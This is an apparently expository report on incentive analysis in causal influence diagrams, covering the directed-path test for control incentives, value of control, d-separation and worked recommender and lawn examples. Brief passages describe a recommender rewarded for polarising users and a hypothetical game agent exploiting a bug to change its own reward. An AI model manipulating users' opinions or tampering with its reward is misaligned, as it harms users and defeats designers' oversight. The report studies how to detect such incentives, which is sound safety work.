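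The same change works for any diagram with a flagged variable. Suppose there are m nodes besides the decision, k of which are utilities, and each of the m nodes departs from its copying rule with probability δ. In the context where all observations are 0, choosing 1 gives an expected utility of at least 1 − mδ. Choosing 0, or choosing 1 and making the swap, gives at most kmδ. If δ is smaller than 1/((k + 1)m), every optimal policy chooses 1 in this context and the swap lowers its expected utility, so the theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

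### Why dependence is not enough

Causal modelling already had a completeness theorem of this kind for d-separation, a rule that uses the graph to determine whether two variables must be independent, given the values of some others. If the rule does not establish independence, the two variables are dependent in some model with that graph. Completeness for incentives does not follow from this theorem alone.

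Everitt and colleagues explain why this doesn't settle questions about incentives in their discussion of the value of information, which is the utility an agent gains from observing a variable before it decides. If utility depends on the variable, the probability distribution of utility changes with the variable's value, but the average utility and the best utility the agent can reach may stay the same.

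Suppose a user with moderate opinions always clicks 5 times, while a user with polarised opinions clicks either 0 or 10 times with equal probability. Opinions then affect the distribution of clicks but not the average, which is 5 in both cases. If posts determine opinions and affect clicks in no other way, there is a directed path from posts through opinions to clicks, and each variable on the path affects the next. But the model has no control incentive on opinions, since changing them between moderate and polarised leaves expected clicks at 5.

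An observation can change the utility an agent expects without helping it decide. If utility is the sum of the decision and the weather, better weather raises expected utility, but the best decision is the same in any weather, so a forecast doesn't help the agent decide. In 1999, Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove that a test for useful observations is complete by showing that the distribution of utility depends on the observation. Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the observation is useful, and they complete the proof by constructing a model in which the agent needs the observation to do as well as possible.

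That model is more elaborate than the copying model because information can reach the agent along paths where the arrows change direction. In a simple case, two variables, S₀ and S₁, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches S₁ and loses 1 if it has the opposite sign. It observes S₀ and the product S₀ × S₁. Neither observation alone reveals anything about S₁, but multiplying them gives S₁ exactly, so the agent needs both.

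Control incentives are easier to handle because the relevant paths are directed, so copying carries the decision's value from one end to the other. The copying model also meets two conditions that dependence alone does not guarantee: the swap changes expected utility, from 1 to 0, and does so under every optimal policy.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, variables with finitely many possible values, and independent noise terms. The proof relies on some of these assumptions more than others.

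Neither the soundness proof nor the completeness proof needs the noise terms to be independent. The soundness proof applies to each noise setting separately, and the copying model doesn't use the noise. So the directed-path test would remain sound and complete for models with correlated noise. Independence does matter for tests based on d-separation, including the one for the value of information.

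Finite domains matter because the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, which holds trivially if there is no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can choose any number strictly between 0 and 1, and its utility is the number it chooses. For any choice there is a slightly higher one, so no policy is optimal. Taken literally, the definition then implies a control incentive on every variable, including those the decision can't affect. With finitely many decisions and observations, there is always an optimal policy, and the soundness proof shows that a cleared variable has no control incentive.

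The agent's noise term also has finitely many values, so a policy can randomise only with certain probabilities. The longer treatment notes this limit but avoids a continuous noise term because of the mathematical complications. The limit doesn't matter here, because an agent making a single decision can always do as well with a fixed choice in each context as with a random one.

### Sets of variables

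Designers may be concerned about several variables at once. The longer treatment defines a control incentive on a set of variables W. There is an incentive in a given context if, for every optimal policy, expected utility changes when all the variables in W together take the values that another decision would have given them. A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path from the decision to a utility passes through at least one member of W.

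The soundness proof needs one extra step. Suppose no such path exists, and divide W into the members that descend from the decision and those that don't. The non-descendants would have the same values under any decision, so swapping them changes nothing. The descendants can't have a path to a utility, since the decision would then have one through them, so swapping them doesn't affect utility either. The completeness proof uses the copying model along a path through a member of W. The swap sets every member of W on that path to 0, and the last of them passes the 0 on to the utility.

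A set therefore passes the graph test exactly when each of its members does, so the designers don't need a separate test for sets. But in a particular model, a set can have an incentive when none of its members has one. Suppose a clinic's booking system decides whether to remind a patient of an appointment. A reminder goes out by both email and text, and the patient attends if at least one arrives. The system earns 1 if the patient attends and 0 otherwise, and both messages always arrive.

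The optimal decision is to send the reminder. If we replace only the email with what would have happened without a reminder, the text still arrives and the patient still attends. If we replace only the text, the email still arrives and the patient still attends. So there is no control incentive on either message alone. If we replace both, the patient doesn't attend and utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is a control incentive on the pair. Checking the variables one at a time would miss this incentive.

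There can also be an incentive on each of two variables but none on the pair. Let D be 0 or 1, let A and B both copy D, and let utility be D + A − B. The best choice is D = 1, with a utility of 1. Swapping A for its value under decision 0 lowers utility to 0, and swapping B raises it to 2, so there is an incentive on each. Swapping both together leaves utility at 1, so there is none on the pair. The graph test flags A, B and the pair in both examples.

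### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, whether it has an incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. The longer treatment illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent enters two digits, the lock stores each one, and utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

To analyse the second decision, we fix a rule for the first. If that rule enters a 9, the agent's best second digit is also 9, and the lock opens. Replacing the stored second digit with an 8 would keep the lock shut, so there is a control incentive on the stored digit. If the rule enters an 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so replacing the stored digit makes no difference and there is no control incentive on it.

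So we need to specify which rules the other decisions follow. The longer treatment distinguishes four possibilities, depending on whether the incentive must be present under all policies or at least one, and whether only optimal policies count.

| The incentive is present under | Second digit of the lock | Does a "no" from the test rule it out? | If the test flags a variable, does some compatible model have it? |
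|---|---|---|---|
| every policy | no | yes | not always |
| every optimal policy | yes | yes | not always |
| at least one optimal policy | yes | yes | yes |
| at least one policy | yes | yes | yes |

An incentive that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it. The test is applied to one decision at a time, treating all the others as structure nodes and searching for directed paths as before. If it rules out an incentive on a variable, none of the four kinds of incentive exists for that variable at that decision. The longer treatment proves this. The original soundness proof still applies because it works for any functions at the other nodes, including any rules that the other decisions might follow.

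Completeness for an incentive under at least one policy follows from the single-decision theorem, because we can choose the rules for the other decisions just as we choose functions for structure nodes. The test is also complete for an incentive under at least one optimal policy. If the path passes through other decisions, each can copy the node before it, because it observes that node. If the decision under study then chooses 1, the total utility is 1, the most any policy can achieve in the copying model. The combined policy is therefore optimal, and the incentive is present under it.

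The test is not complete if an incentive must hold under every optimal policy. Suppose an agent's first decision determines a message, the agent reads the message before making its second decision, and only the second decision directly affects utility. The diagram is D₁ → message → D₂ → U, and the test for the first decision flags the message. But in any model with this diagram, the agent can act optimally by ignoring the message and always making the second decision with the highest expected utility. Under that policy, changing the message has no effect on the second decision or utility. So no compatible model has an incentive on the message under every optimal policy, and hence none has one under every policy. The test is still sound under this requirement, but it may flag more variables than it needs to.

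The value of information raises similar difficulties. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, show that the method for constructing a model with one decision can fail when there are two. In the single-decision construction, the agent observes a random bit and earns 1 if its decision matches the bit. If a later decision can also observe the bit, it can match it instead. Observing the bit then has no value for the first decision, even though it would have value in other models with the same diagram.

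The solution gives the second decision a task whose success depends on the first. The agent's first decision determines which of two more random bits it can see at the second. There, the agent must name one of the two bits and state its value. It earns 1 if the value is right and another 1 if the position of the named bit (0 or 1) matches the original random bit. To be sure of both rewards, the agent must use its first decision to reveal the bit in the matching position, which requires observing the original bit when making that decision.

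With constructions of this kind, van Merwijk and colleagues prove completeness for soluble diagrams, in which the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering an earlier decision. The criterion is incomplete there because the agent can settle on a best first choice in advance, which leaves it nothing to remember. The longer treatment of control incentives has no comparable theorem for incentives that must be present under every optimal policy.

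These results also assume that the rules for the other decisions stay fixed, which is unsafe when something else adapts to the agent, as with the actor and the critic. If a rival studies the agent's policy and adapts to it, the policy can influence the rival without any arrow in the diagram to represent that influence. The agent could then have an incentive on a variable that the test clears. The longer treatment warns of this, but also notes that modelling the rival as an agent may help. Assuming that the rival acts in its own interest limits what it might do, which may let us rule out some incentives that the single-agent test can't. That treatment leaves a full analysis of both effects to future work.

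## The earlier intervention-incentive test and why it was replaced

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent would gain if it could control some other variable as well as make its decision, and they proved a graphical test for this. The proof is still valid, but the test picks out many variables that the agent cannot influence, so the group later replaced it with the directed-path test.

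### Choosing a variable's function

Under the 2019 definition, an agent has an intervention incentive on X if it could reach a higher expected utility by choosing how X behaves as well as choosing its policy. With structural functions, the condition is

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g],

where U is total utility, g is a new function for X, and U_g is the utility when g replaces the old function. The new function has to respect the diagram, so it can use only X's parents and X's noise term. Setting X to a constant, as in do(X = x), is a special case.

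The difference between the two sides is the value of control of X, a quantity decision analysts were already using. Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control X in the best possible way. X has an intervention incentive when this value is above zero.

The wizard changes X directly and affects everything else only through X. Real ways of changing a variable usually have other effects too. Shachter and Heckerman recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The value of control measures what the wealth would be worth to him without that side effect.

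### Rain, a forecast and a newspaper

The Causal Incentives Working Group's example of Mr Jones's lawn illustrates the definition. Rain affects both the weather forecast and the grass. Mr Jones sees the forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to turn on the sprinkler, which also affects the grass.

The following numbers are invented. It rains with probability 0.3, and rain always wets the grass. The sprinkler wets the grass with probability 0.8 when it is on. Utility is 1 if the grass is wet and 0 if it is dry. Expected utility is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with the sprinkler on and 0.3 with it off. Watering does not itself reduce utility, so Mr Jones should turn on the sprinkler whatever the forecast, and his best expected utility is 0.86.

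If he could also control the rain, he would make it rain every day and get a utility of 1. The value of control for rain is therefore 1 − 0.86 = 0.14, so he has an intervention incentive on the rain.

The person controlling the sprinkler has no control incentive on rain, because the sprinkler doesn't affect it. If rain is set to the value it would have had with the sprinkler off, expected utility is still 0.86.

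The forecast shows why the definition lets the agent choose a function and not just a value. Suppose running the sprinkler costs 0.2 and the weather station is broken and always predicts dry weather. The forecast is then useless, so Mr Jones's best policy is to water every day, which gives an expected utility of 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66. Forcing the forecast to read "rain" every day would be no better. But if he could make the forecast match the actual rain, he would leave the sprinkler off on rainy days, for a utility of 1, and run it on dry days, for an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. His expected utility would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the value of control of the forecast is 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06.

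Shachter and Heckerman make the same point with a firm that decides how much stock to hold after seeing a demand forecast. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" earns the firm nothing, because the forecast then contains no information about demand, but improving the forecast's quality can earn a great deal. If the forecast has as many possible values as demand itself, the best possible forecast is worth as much as knowing demand.

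A better forecast helps only because Mr Jones changes his policy in response, so the right-hand side of the definition maximises over the policy and the new function together.

### Which observations an agent can ignore

The newspaper also has a directed path to the grass, because Mr Jones sees whether it has arrived before he chooses. But controlling the newspaper would not help him, since its arrival gives him no information about the weather. The 2019 test therefore removes such information links before checking for paths.

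To find them, the test uses d-separation, the rule that the previous section mentioned for reading independence off a graph. It concerns paths that may follow arrows in either direction. Given a set of known variables, a path is closed if it meets either of these conditions:

- It passes through a known variable along a chain (A → B → C) or at a fork (A ← B → C), where B is the known variable.
- It passes through a collider, a node where two arrowheads meet (A → B ← C), and neither B nor any descendant of B is known.

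Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. They are then independent, given the known variables, in every model that fits the graph.

The less obvious rule is that knowing a common effect, or collider, can make its causes informative about each other. For example, rain and the sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who finds the grass wet and the sprinkler off can infer that it rained.

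An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and all the other observations. To test the newspaper in the lawn diagram, we condition on the sprinkler decision and the forecast. One path runs newspaper → sprinkler → grass, and conditioning on the decision blocks it. Another runs newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← rain → grass. Conditioning on the decision opens this path at the collider, but conditioning on the forecast blocks it. The newspaper is therefore nonrequisite.

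The path forecast ← rain → grass stays open because Mr Jones doesn't see the rain itself, so the forecast is requisite and its link stays in the diagram.

The main example in Everitt and colleagues' preprint is a fitness system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It sees a step count from a tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. By d-separation, the estimate adds no information about physical activity beyond the step count, because the only path from the estimate to physical activity goes through the known step count.

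### Removing the links one at a time or all at once

The minimal reduction is the diagram that remains after removing every nonrequisite link. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined it the same way under the name "trimmed graph", but in their conclusion they referred to "iterative pruning". The 2021 paper removes the links in a single step. The two procedures could give different results if removing one link changed whether another was requisite.

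In a particular model, Mr Jones might read two forecasts that always agree. He can then ignore either of them but not both, so someone who tested each forecast separately and dropped every one that failed the test would leave him with no forecast.

This mistake doesn't arise with d-separation. The graph has an open path from each forecast through rain to the grass, even when the other forecast is known, so both are requisite. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that d-separation has an intersection property: if A and B each add nothing about utility once the other is known, then together they add nothing. Applying this repeatedly shows that the nonrequisite observations are uninformative as a group, given the decision and the requisite observations.

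They use this to build an optimal policy that ignores all the nonrequisite observations. They take any optimal policy and feed it one fixed, possible value for each of these observations, whatever the agent sees. Mr Jones, for example, might act every day as if the newspaper had arrived. The real values don't affect the expected utility of any decision, so the new policy does as well as the old one.

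The same properties show that the order of removal doesn't matter. A nonrequisite observation stays nonrequisite after another is removed, because the nonrequisite observations are uninformative as a group. A requisite observation W also stays requisite when the link from a nonrequisite observation O is removed. Otherwise, W would add nothing to the remaining observations. Since O already adds nothing to W and the others, the pair would add nothing, so W would have been nonrequisite with O present, contradicting the assumption. Removing links one at a time and testing again after each removal therefore gives the same diagram as removing all the nonrequisite links at once.

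This holds for diagrams with one decision. With several, the modeller may have to repeat the procedure. Suppose Mr Jones waters in the morning and again in the evening, sees the newspaper before both decisions, and remembers in the evening what he did in the morning. The newspaper is nonrequisite for the evening decision. It counts as requisite for the morning decision at first, because it might predict what he will do in the evening. It becomes nonrequisite only after the modeller removes its link to the evening decision.

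### The test and its two kinds of path

Under the 2019 test, there is an intervention incentive on X in a diagram with one decision exactly when X is not the decision and the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. The test excludes the decision because the agent already controls it. An earlier, coarser criterion, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Shachter's 1986 work, requires only that X be an ancestor of a utility. That criterion never misses a variable with an intervention incentive, but it would wrongly include the newspaper.

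A path from X to utility that avoids the decision indicates that the agent could gain by controlling utility through X. In the fitness example, more physical activity makes the user fitter, so the system would gain from increasing it. A path that goes through the decision can indicate that the agent would benefit from better information. Updating the tracker's firmware would make the step count more accurate, so the system could recommend a better calorie intake. A variable may have both kinds of path, as rain does.

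Some paths through the decision have nothing to do with information. If Mr Jones could see the rain directly, rain would have an arrow into the sprinkler decision, but controlling the rain couldn't make his observation more accurate, because it would already be exact. Everitt and colleagues therefore also require the path to pass through an observation that would still be requisite if all its outgoing arrows were removed. The forecast meets this condition because of its link back to rain, whereas rain, if he observed it, would not. They note that every variable with an intervention incentive has at least one of the two reasons for it.

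A variable that is useful to observe is also not always useful to control, and vice versa. Dirty gym clothes are a sign that the user has been exercising, so observing them could help the fitness system, but making them dirty would not help because they have no effect on fitness. Conversely, if the system already knows exactly how the tracker's firmware works, learning about the tracker's designer adds nothing, but making the designer more skilful would have led to a better tracker.

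### The proof

To prove soundness, suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to any utility, and let g be any new function for X. The model with g still fits the original diagram, because g uses only X's parents and noise. This model therefore has an optimal policy that ignores all nonrequisite observations.

Under this policy, every dependency follows an arrow in the minimal reduction, where no directed path leads from X to a utility. Switching X back to its old function therefore leaves expected utility unchanged. The same policy is available in the original model, so the best policy there does at least as well. Control of X can't raise the maximum expected utility, so its value is zero.

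Proving the test complete requires, for each variable X that it flags, a model in which control of X has positive value. If the path from X to utility does not pass through the decision, the construction resembles the copying model. X is always 0, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility is then 0 whatever the agent decides, but rises to 1 if the agent can also set X to 1.

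If the path goes through the decision, X has to control the quality of the agent's information in the model. The fitness example can be made into such a model. Let activity be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let firmware always be 0, and let the step count be firmware × activity. The system chooses a calorie intake of −1 or 1, and fitness is intake × activity. With the firmware at 0, the step count is always 0 and gives no information about activity, so every policy has an average fitness of 0. If the system could set the firmware to 1, the step count would equal activity, and the system could match the intake to the step count and get a fitness of 1 every time.

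For larger diagrams, Everitt and colleagues combine this device with the products of signs from their completeness proof for the value of information. X again acts as a switch that makes a useless observation useful.

### Question-answering systems

Everitt and colleagues applied the 2019 test to a system whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. People act on its answers, so it can affect the world, although it seems safer than a system that acts in the world directly because its answers are its only influence. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail as a result.

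In the diagram of the question-answering system, the reward depends on the query, the answer and the state of the world, and the answer affects that state. The test finds an intervention incentive on the state of the world, so the system could gain if events came to match its answers.

They then examined the counterfactual oracle, a remedy Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2017. After someone submits a query, a biased coin selects one of two modes. In read mode, people read the answer, and the system's reward is 0 whether or not the answer is right. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine later compares it with what happened and gives the system a reward of 1 or −1.

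Read mode has no arrows into the reward, so the test shows no intervention incentive on the state of the world. Reward mode has an arrow from the world to the reward but none from the answer to the world. The test still flags the state of the world there, so Everitt and colleagues have to add separately that the system cannot influence it. The directed-path test rules out a control incentive in both modes in one step, since neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward.

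This analysis depends on drawing the two modes as separate diagrams. If a modeller puts both in one diagram, with the coin as a node, the diagram needs arrows from answer to world and from world to reward. The directed-path test then flags the state of the world. Yet a model of the oracle has no control incentive on that state, because the answer doesn't affect the world whenever the reward depends on the world.

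### Why the definition changed

In their 2020 preprint, Carey and colleagues gave one reason for revising their 2019 definitions: they included events that an agent can't feasibly achieve. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning at once, even if none of its moves can cause that. The observation incentive had the same problem, since a pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The old definitions overstated the incentives that shape what an agent does.

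The 2019 preprint had already come close to this distinction. Everitt and colleagues avoided the phrase "control incentive" because they thought it should apply only to variables that the agent can influence within the model. They wanted incentives to help predict behaviour, and an agent can't act on an incentive to change something it can't influence. They called the broader notion an "intervention" incentive because the word suggested a change from outside the model. The 2020 preprint used the phrase "control incentive" and gave it its own definition.

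None of this refuted the 2019 theorem. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues restated it as the value-of-control criterion, with the same condition on the graph and a new proof that works with structural functions. They dropped the claim that a positive value of control amounts to an incentive. They also gave a new definition of what an agent might use its decision to control, along with the directed-path test for it.

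There was also an argument for counting variables that the agent cannot influence according to the diagram. A diagram is an approximation, and an agent may be able to influence something that the designers thought was fixed. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A game-playing agent could use such a trick to change its own reward. If the designers' diagram has no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward function, the directed-path test does not flag the reward function, but the value-of-control test does.

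The value-of-control test is less sensitive to that mistake because it doesn't check whether the decision can reach X. It still depends on the arrows between X and the utility, so if one of those is missing, both tests may wrongly rule out X.

### How the two tests compare

The value-of-control test flags every non-decision node that the directed-path test flags. If a path runs from the decision through X to a utility, the part after X can't return to the decision without creating a cycle, so it contains no information links. Pruning removes only information links, so the path survives in the minimal reduction.

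This also explains why the directed-path test needs no pruning. Pruning affects only paths that go through the decision, and no such path can start from a variable that the decision influences, so the two tests always agree on these variables. The directed-path test is the value-of-control test restricted to descendants of the decision, with the decision itself added when it has a path to a utility.

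| Node | Path to the grass in the minimal reduction | Descends from the sprinkler decision | Value-of-control test | Directed-path test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | flagged | cleared |
| Forecast | yes, through the decision | no | flagged | cleared |
| Newspaper | no | no | cleared | cleared |
| Sprinkler (decision) | yes | yes | not applicable | flagged |
| Grass (utility) | yes | yes | flagged | flagged |

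In the recommender, nothing needs pruning, and the value-of-control test flags every node except the decision. As Everitt and colleagues point out, these include the user's original opinions and the system's model of them, which the choice of posts cannot change. The designers would learn little from the test. The directed-path test flags only influenced opinions and clicks.

The relation between the tests holds for diagrams but not inside a particular model, where a variable can have a control incentive but no value of control. In the copying model from the completeness proof, X copies the decision and utility copies X, so X has a control incentive. But controlling X directly has zero value, because the agent's decision already sets X to its best value and achieves the maximum utility of 1.

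The value of control compares the agent's best result with what it could achieve if it could also set X directly. The control incentive compares the agent's result with what it would get if its decision no longer affected X in the same way. An agent that already has complete influence over X would gain nothing from being able to set it directly, however much it relies on that influence.

If X copies the decision only 90 per cent of the time and is otherwise 0, there is both a positive value of control and a control incentive. Choosing 1 gives an expected utility of 0.9. Direct control of X would raise this to 1, and replacing X with its value under decision 0 would lower it to 0. The original copying model has only the control incentive, but it shares a diagram with this model, so the diagram admits both.

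The invented recommender from the start of this report also has both a positive value of control over opinion and an instrumental control incentive on it. Political posts get 8.2 clicks on average, but would get only 4.6 if users kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them. If the system could also set opinions directly, it would polarise everybody and get 10 clicks, so the value of control is 1.8. The system already gets most of its benefit from opinions through its choice of posts, and the value of control counts only the remainder. A small value of control is therefore not evidence that the system has little reason to influence opinions.

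The choice between the tests therefore depends on what the designer wants to know.

| Question | What to use | Result for the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables might the agent use its decision to control? | Directed-path test | Grass (and, trivially, the sprinkler) |
| Which variables would the agent gain from controlling if it could? | Value-of-control test | Rain, forecast and grass |
| Which variables might become targets if the agent has abilities that the diagram leaves out? | Value-of-control test | Rain and forecast, in addition to grass |
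| Where could control give the agent better information? | Value-of-control test, looking at paths through the decision | Forecast and rain |
| Which observations can an optimal policy always ignore? | D-separation | Newspaper |
| How much would control of a variable be worth? | A model with numbers, since no graph test can tell | 0.14 for rain when watering is free |

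## From a possible incentive to an incentive in a particular model

When the directed-path test flags a variable, the designers know that some model with their diagram has a control incentive on it. They don't know whether their own system has one, or how strong it would be. To find out, they have to specify the model's functions and compare two expected utilities.

### Checking a filled-in model

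The check covers one variable X in a model with a single decision.

1. For each context that can arise, calculate the expected utility of every decision and keep those that reach the maximum. The optimal policies are the ones that choose only among these best decisions.
2. For each best decision and each alternative d, calculate E[U_{X_d}], the expected utility after swapping X for its value under d.
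3. Compare this with E[U], the expected utility without the swap. If some optimal policy gives equality for every d, there is no control incentive on X in that context. Otherwise there is one.

The cut-down recommender is a convenient example, with the arrows D → X, X → U and D → U. Let D be 1 if the system shows political posts and 0 if it shows apolitical ones. X is 1 if the user ends up polarised and 0 if not, and U is the probability of a click. The system observes nothing, so there is only one context. Unless stated otherwise, X = D, so political posts always polarise the user and apolitical posts never do.

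If U = 0.3 + 0.4X, political posts give an expected utility of 0.7 and apolitical posts give 0.3, so the only optimal policy is to show political posts. The user would have stayed moderate if shown apolitical posts, so X_0 = 0. If the posts stay political but X is set to 0, expected utility falls to 0.3. The model therefore has a control incentive on opinion, and its size, E[U] − E[U_{X_d}], is 0.4.

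The table repeats the calculation for other functions. Every row uses the same diagram, so the directed-path test flags X in each one.

| Functions | Best decision | E[U] | E[U_{X_d}] for the other decision d | Incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0.3 + 0.4X | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes |
| U = 0.3 + 0.4X, but X is always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| U = 0.3 + 0.4D + 0.001X | 1 | 0.701 | 0.7 | yes |
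| U = 0.5 + 0.4D − 0.1X | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes |
| U = 1 if D = 0, and U = X if D = 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 if D = 0, 0 if D = 1 | no |

For models of this kind there is a short formula. Let p_d be the probability that X = 1 under decision d, and let u_{ax} be the expected utility when the decision is a and X has the value x. If the best decision is 1, the size of the incentive is

(p_1 − p_0) × (u_{11} − u_{10}).

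The first factor is the decision's effect on X, and the second is X's effect on utility given the decision the agent actually makes. If the best decision is 0, the size is (p_0 − p_1) × (u_{01} − u_{00}). In the second row of the table, the first factor is zero because nothing the system shows can polarise anyone, so there is no control incentive on X. X still has a positive value of control, because a system that could set opinions directly would gain 0.4 in that model.

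The third row has an incentive of 0.001. The definition has no threshold, so this counts as an incentive just as 0.4 does, although the system would show political posts even if they had no effect on opinions. Whether designers can ignore such a small incentive depends on scale. A recommender that shows one post to each of a billion users would get about a million extra clicks from it.

### An effect that costs the agent utility

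In the fourth row, political posts are worth 0.4 directly, but they also polarise users, and polarised users click a little less. The system shows political posts anyway, because 0.8 is better than 0.5. If its posts had no effect on opinion it would get 0.9, so its influence on opinion lowers what it gets by 0.1. There is still a control incentive under the 2021 definition, which requires only that the two expectations differ.

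This doesn't fit the usual informal descriptions. Carey introduces control incentives as cases where an agent can influence a variable "and thereby increase the expected utility", and later, when comparing them with notions of intent, describes the swap as lowering the agent's performance. His formal definition doesn't require either. It keeps the 2021 inequality and the clause about all optimal policies, and only replaces the single variable with a set.

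The inequality makes more sense on the earlier reading, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. If the system in the fourth row had one feed that only shaped opinions and another that users could click on, it would make the first apolitical and the second political, and get a utility of 0.9. So it has a reason to keep users moderate, but with a single feed it can't do so without giving up the 0.4 it gets from political posts.

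To count only the cases where influence on X helps the agent, a modeller can require E[U_{X_d}] < E[U] for some d. The directed-path test is sound and complete for this narrower definition too. When the test rules out an incentive on X, the two expectations are equal, and in the copying model from the completeness proof, replacing X with X_d lowers utility from 1 to 0. The graph alone therefore can't show whether influence on X helps or hurts the agent, so the modeller has to check the sign of the difference between the two expectations.

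### Ties between optimal policies

In the fifth row, the user is always polarised. Apolitical posts always get a click, and political posts get one only if the user is polarised, so both decisions give a utility of 1. The swap would reduce the utility of showing political posts from 1 to 0, but it wouldn't affect the utility of showing apolitical posts. Because one optimal policy doesn't depend on the user's opinion, X, the model has no control incentive on X.

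This result is sensitive to changes of a thousandth in one number. If apolitical posts get a click with probability 0.999 instead of 1, political posts become the only best choice and the model has an incentive of size 1, the largest possible on this scale. If both kinds of post get a click with probability 1 but apolitical posts earn a bonus of 0.001, apolitical posts become the only best choice and there is no incentive.

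In the tied model, a system that happens to choose political posts will still rely on polarising people, even though it has no incentive to polarise them.

Allowing randomised policies can also change whether a model meets the definition of a control incentive. When a policy mixes several best decisions, the effect of the swap is a weighted average of its effects on each of them, and these can cancel. Suppose there are three decisions. Decisions 0 and 1 leave X at 0 and give a utility of 1, while decision 2 sets X to 1 and gives a utility of 0. If X were 1, decision 0 would give 2 and decision 1 would give 0. Swapping in X_2 = 1 therefore changes the utility of always choosing 0 and of always choosing 1, but an agent that tosses a fair coin between them still averages 1. The coin-tossing policy is optimal, so by the letter of the definition there is no incentive, even though a check of the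 two deterministic policies would have found one. This problem can't arise when every context has a single best decision.

### Which alternative decision to use

The definition has to specify how d is quantified, and the 2021 wording leaves this open. The quantifier can't be "for every d", because if d is the decision the agent makes anyway, the swap changes nothing, so no model would ever have an incentive.

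A modeller therefore has to try every d to see whether any of them changes the utility. Suppose the first recommender in the table could also show celebrity gossip, which polarises users as reliably as politics but never gets a click. Swapping in the opinion users would have had after the gossip leaves utility at 0.7, so only the comparison with apolitical posts shows the incentive.

The definition could require a single d that works for all optimal policies, or it could let each policy have its own. Carey and colleagues settled this in 2020 by letting d depend on the policy. The difference matters in a model where X = D and the user clicks exactly when X matches D. Both decisions give a utility of 1. An agent that shows political posts would get 0 if the user had the opinion that apolitical posts produce, and an agent that shows apolitical posts would get 0 in the opposite case. Every optimal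 policy therefore relies on X, and there is an incentive under the 2020 definition. If a single d had to work for all policies, there would be no incentive, because an agent that always chooses d loses nothing when X is replaced by X_d. The 2020 reading is more sensible here, and the three steps above use it.

The two papers' definitions also differ in whether the context or the policy comes first, but the order makes no difference. Expected utility in a context, with or without the swap, depends only on what the policy does in that context. Suppose that in each context some optimal policy is unaffected by the swap. An agent can combine these policies by following, in each context, one that is unaffected there. The combined policy is also optimal and is unaffected in every context, so there is no incentive under either order. The argument applies only to contexts that can arise, since an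 expectation conditional on an impossible context is undefined.

### Effects that cancel between users

Opinions may matter a great deal to individual users without mattering on average. Suppose there are two types of user in equal numbers, with T = 1 or T = −1, and

U = 0.5 + 0.1D + 0.2 × T × X.

Polarisation makes the first type click more and the second type click less, by the same amount. If the system can't observe T, it shows political posts to everyone, because their average click probability is 0.6 (0.8 for the first type and 0.4 for the second), compared with 0.5 for apolitical posts. Setting X to 0 while the posts stay political gives both types a click probability of 0.6. This changes every user's click probability by 0.2 but leaves the average the same, so there is no control incentive on opinion.

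If the system can observe the type, it shows political posts to the first type, for a utility of 0.8, and apolitical posts to the second, for 0.5. Each type is a separate context. For the first, replacing X with its value under apolitical posts lowers utility from 0.8 to 0.6. For the second, replacing X with its value under political posts lowers utility from 0.5 to 0.3. The model now has an incentive of size 0.2 in both contexts.

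The new incentive can appear even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the direct value of political posts is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the system shows them to everyone whether or not it sees the type. There is no incentive while the type is hidden. Once the system sees it, the swap lowers utility by 0.2 for the first type and raises it by 0.2 for the second, so there is an incentive in both contexts under the definition. The agent's choices and the users' clicks are the same as before, but the definition averages within each context, and the two types of user are now in separate contexts.

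Giving a recommender more data about its users can therefore create a control incentive on their opinions. The directed-path test doesn't detect this change, because it flags X whether or not there is an arrow from T into the decision.

### How often a flagged variable has an incentive

Two of the five models in the table have no incentive, but they were built that way. Carey notes that we still don't know how often an incentive that a diagram admits is actually present. He suggests that an existing proof about independence could serve as a pattern for answering this question.

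Christopher Meek gave that proof in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995). It shows that if two discrete variables are not d-separated in a graph, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of models. Once the graph and the possible values of each variable are fixed, each model is a point whose coordinates are the entries of its probability tables. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only where a certain polynomial in these coordinates is zero. Because the polynomial is not zero everywhere, the points where it is zero have no volume, just as a curve has no area. There are only finitely many possible independences, so all the exceptions together have no volume either. If the table entries were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of getting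 such an independence would be zero.

The same reasoning works for control incentives. What follows is a derivation on Meek's pattern and not a published theorem.

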